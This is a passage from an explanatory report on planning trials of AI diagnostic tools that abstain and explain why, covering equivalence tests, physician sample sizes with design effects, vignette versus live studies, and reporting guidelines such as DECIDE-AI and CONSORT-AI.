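| Significant drop | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| No significant drop | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with the 85% correct explanations than with fully correct ones, but the result was inconclusive because the 95% interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

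Giving experts the AI's reasons for abstaining could help or harm their work, so a study needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out both an important benefit and an important harm. With a margin of five points, researchers could conclude that the reasons make no important difference if the 90% confidence interval for their effect lies entirely between −5 and +5.

Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this test. They treated any change in the odds of a right answer between a 16% fall and a 20% rise as too small to matter in practice, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was in that range. When they compared the full set of information, including the written explanation, with the basic data, the probability was only 34.8%, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra information was useless.

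### How many physicians the study needs

Suppose that physicians correct 50% of errors with the notice and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 60% with a reason. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent responses per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The responses are not independent, because each physician gives several. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the sample:

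design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of responses per physician, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar one physician's responses are to each other. With 12 responses and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 2.1. Each group therefore needs 384 × 2.1 ≈ 806 responses, or about 68 physicians. Six groups would need 408 physicians. Paying them at the rate Jabbour and colleagues used (a $50 gift card for nine patients) would cost about $54,000.

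This calculation assumes that each physician has 12 errors to correct. When the tool hides its score, researchers have to ask physicians for a first diagnosis before showing the message. If a third of those diagnoses are wrong, each physician has only about four errors to correct. The design effect falls to 1.3, but the study needs about 125 physicians per group.

Asking physicians for a first diagnosis could also prevent a harm the study is meant to detect, because a physician who has already considered heart failure is less likely to forget it when the score is missing. Under the protocol, physicians therefore make a single decision, and the main outcome is the share of final decisions that are correct. All 12 withheld assessments then count towards that outcome, and 68 physicians per group are enough to detect an increase from 50% to 60%.

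Detecting the effect of the reason's content requires a larger study. If the placebo raises the share of right decisions to 55% and the reason raises it to 60%, detecting the five-point difference would take about 268 physicians per group, nearly four times as many as the comparison with the notice. A smaller study should treat the comparison with the notice as its main test and report the comparison with the placebo as an estimate with a wide interval.

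The group with some false reasons provides only three relevant decisions per physician. With 68 physicians, the study could reliably detect a harm of about 15 points but would probably miss a harm of 5 points.

An equivalence test needs even more physicians. If a reason has no effect, showing that its effect is within ten points in either direction takes about 75 physicians per group, and showing that it is within five takes about 300. The wider margin requires fewer physicians, but the five-point improvement in the thousand-case example would then count as unimportant.

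Comparing domains also requires many participants. To detect a ten-point difference between the effect of reasons on physicians and their effect on fact-checkers, researchers would need about 135 people in each of four groups, or 540 in total, even without a placebo.

These figures all assume that the effect is the same for every patient. If the effect of a reason instead has a standard deviation of 15 points across patients, and the study uses 45 patients with withheld scores, the standard error of the average effect would be at least 15/√45, or 2.2 points, even with an unlimited number of physicians. With 68 physicians per group, the chance of detecting a ten-point improvement would fall from 80% to about 66%. Returning to 80% would take about 111 physicians per group or a much larger set of patients.

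The best way to choose the final sample sizes is to simulate the whole study many times, using variation estimated from a pilot. Jabbour and colleagues used simulation to set their target of 250 clinicians. Pilots matter because early assumptions can be too optimistic. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points between participants, but it was 23.7 in the group with fully correct explanations, which helps explain their inconclusive result.

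Most studies of explanations in healthcare are far smaller than this protocol requires. In the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, studies had an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the quantitative studies had 16 or fewer.

### From written cases to live patients

Written cases, also called vignettes, let many physicians judge the same patient and let researchers use false reasons without endangering anyone. But physicians know that their decisions won't affect a patient. They also work from a fixed record, so they can't repeat an X-ray or talk to the family. Researchers can partly make up for the fixed record by adding a button that reveals the missing BNP result but uses up time or points, as long as every group has the button.

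Live use would show whether physicians still read the reasons during a busy shift and whether acting on them helps patients. But each patient normally gets one set of decisions, so researchers can't see what would have happened with a different message. The true diagnosis may also remain uncertain, and researchers should never show deliberately false reasons in live care. A sensible sequence is to test all six groups with vignettes, then try only the most promising message in a small live study before starting a large trial.

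Reporting guidelines exist for both live stages. DECIDE-AI covers early clinical evaluation of AI decision support. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* explains that it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist of 17 AI-specific and ten general items. Researchers must describe the intended users, the current standard practice and how the system will fit into patient care. For an abstaining tool, this description should include who takes over a withheld case and how long that person has to decide.

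CONSORT-AI applies to reports of randomised trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist, including the instructions and skills that users need, the setting, and how the trial handled the system's inputs and outputs. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* notes that CONSORT-AI also covers human-AI interaction and error analysis. A trial of abstention should therefore report wrongful abstentions separately from wrong answers shown to users, and include the exact wording of every message.

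The general CONSORT checklist has changed since CONSORT-AI appeared in 2020. Under the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, researchers should report how they assessed harms, whom they included in each analysis and how they actually delivered the intervention and the comparison. Delivery details matter if, for example, a software fault hides some of the AI's reasons for abstaining.

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reviewed 65 trials and found that they followed a median of 90% of CONSORT-AI's recommendations, although only ten explicitly reported using it. Trials often omitted the algorithm's version. This would be a serious omission in a study of abstention, because a new version or a different threshold could change which cases the AI abstains on and the reasons it gives.
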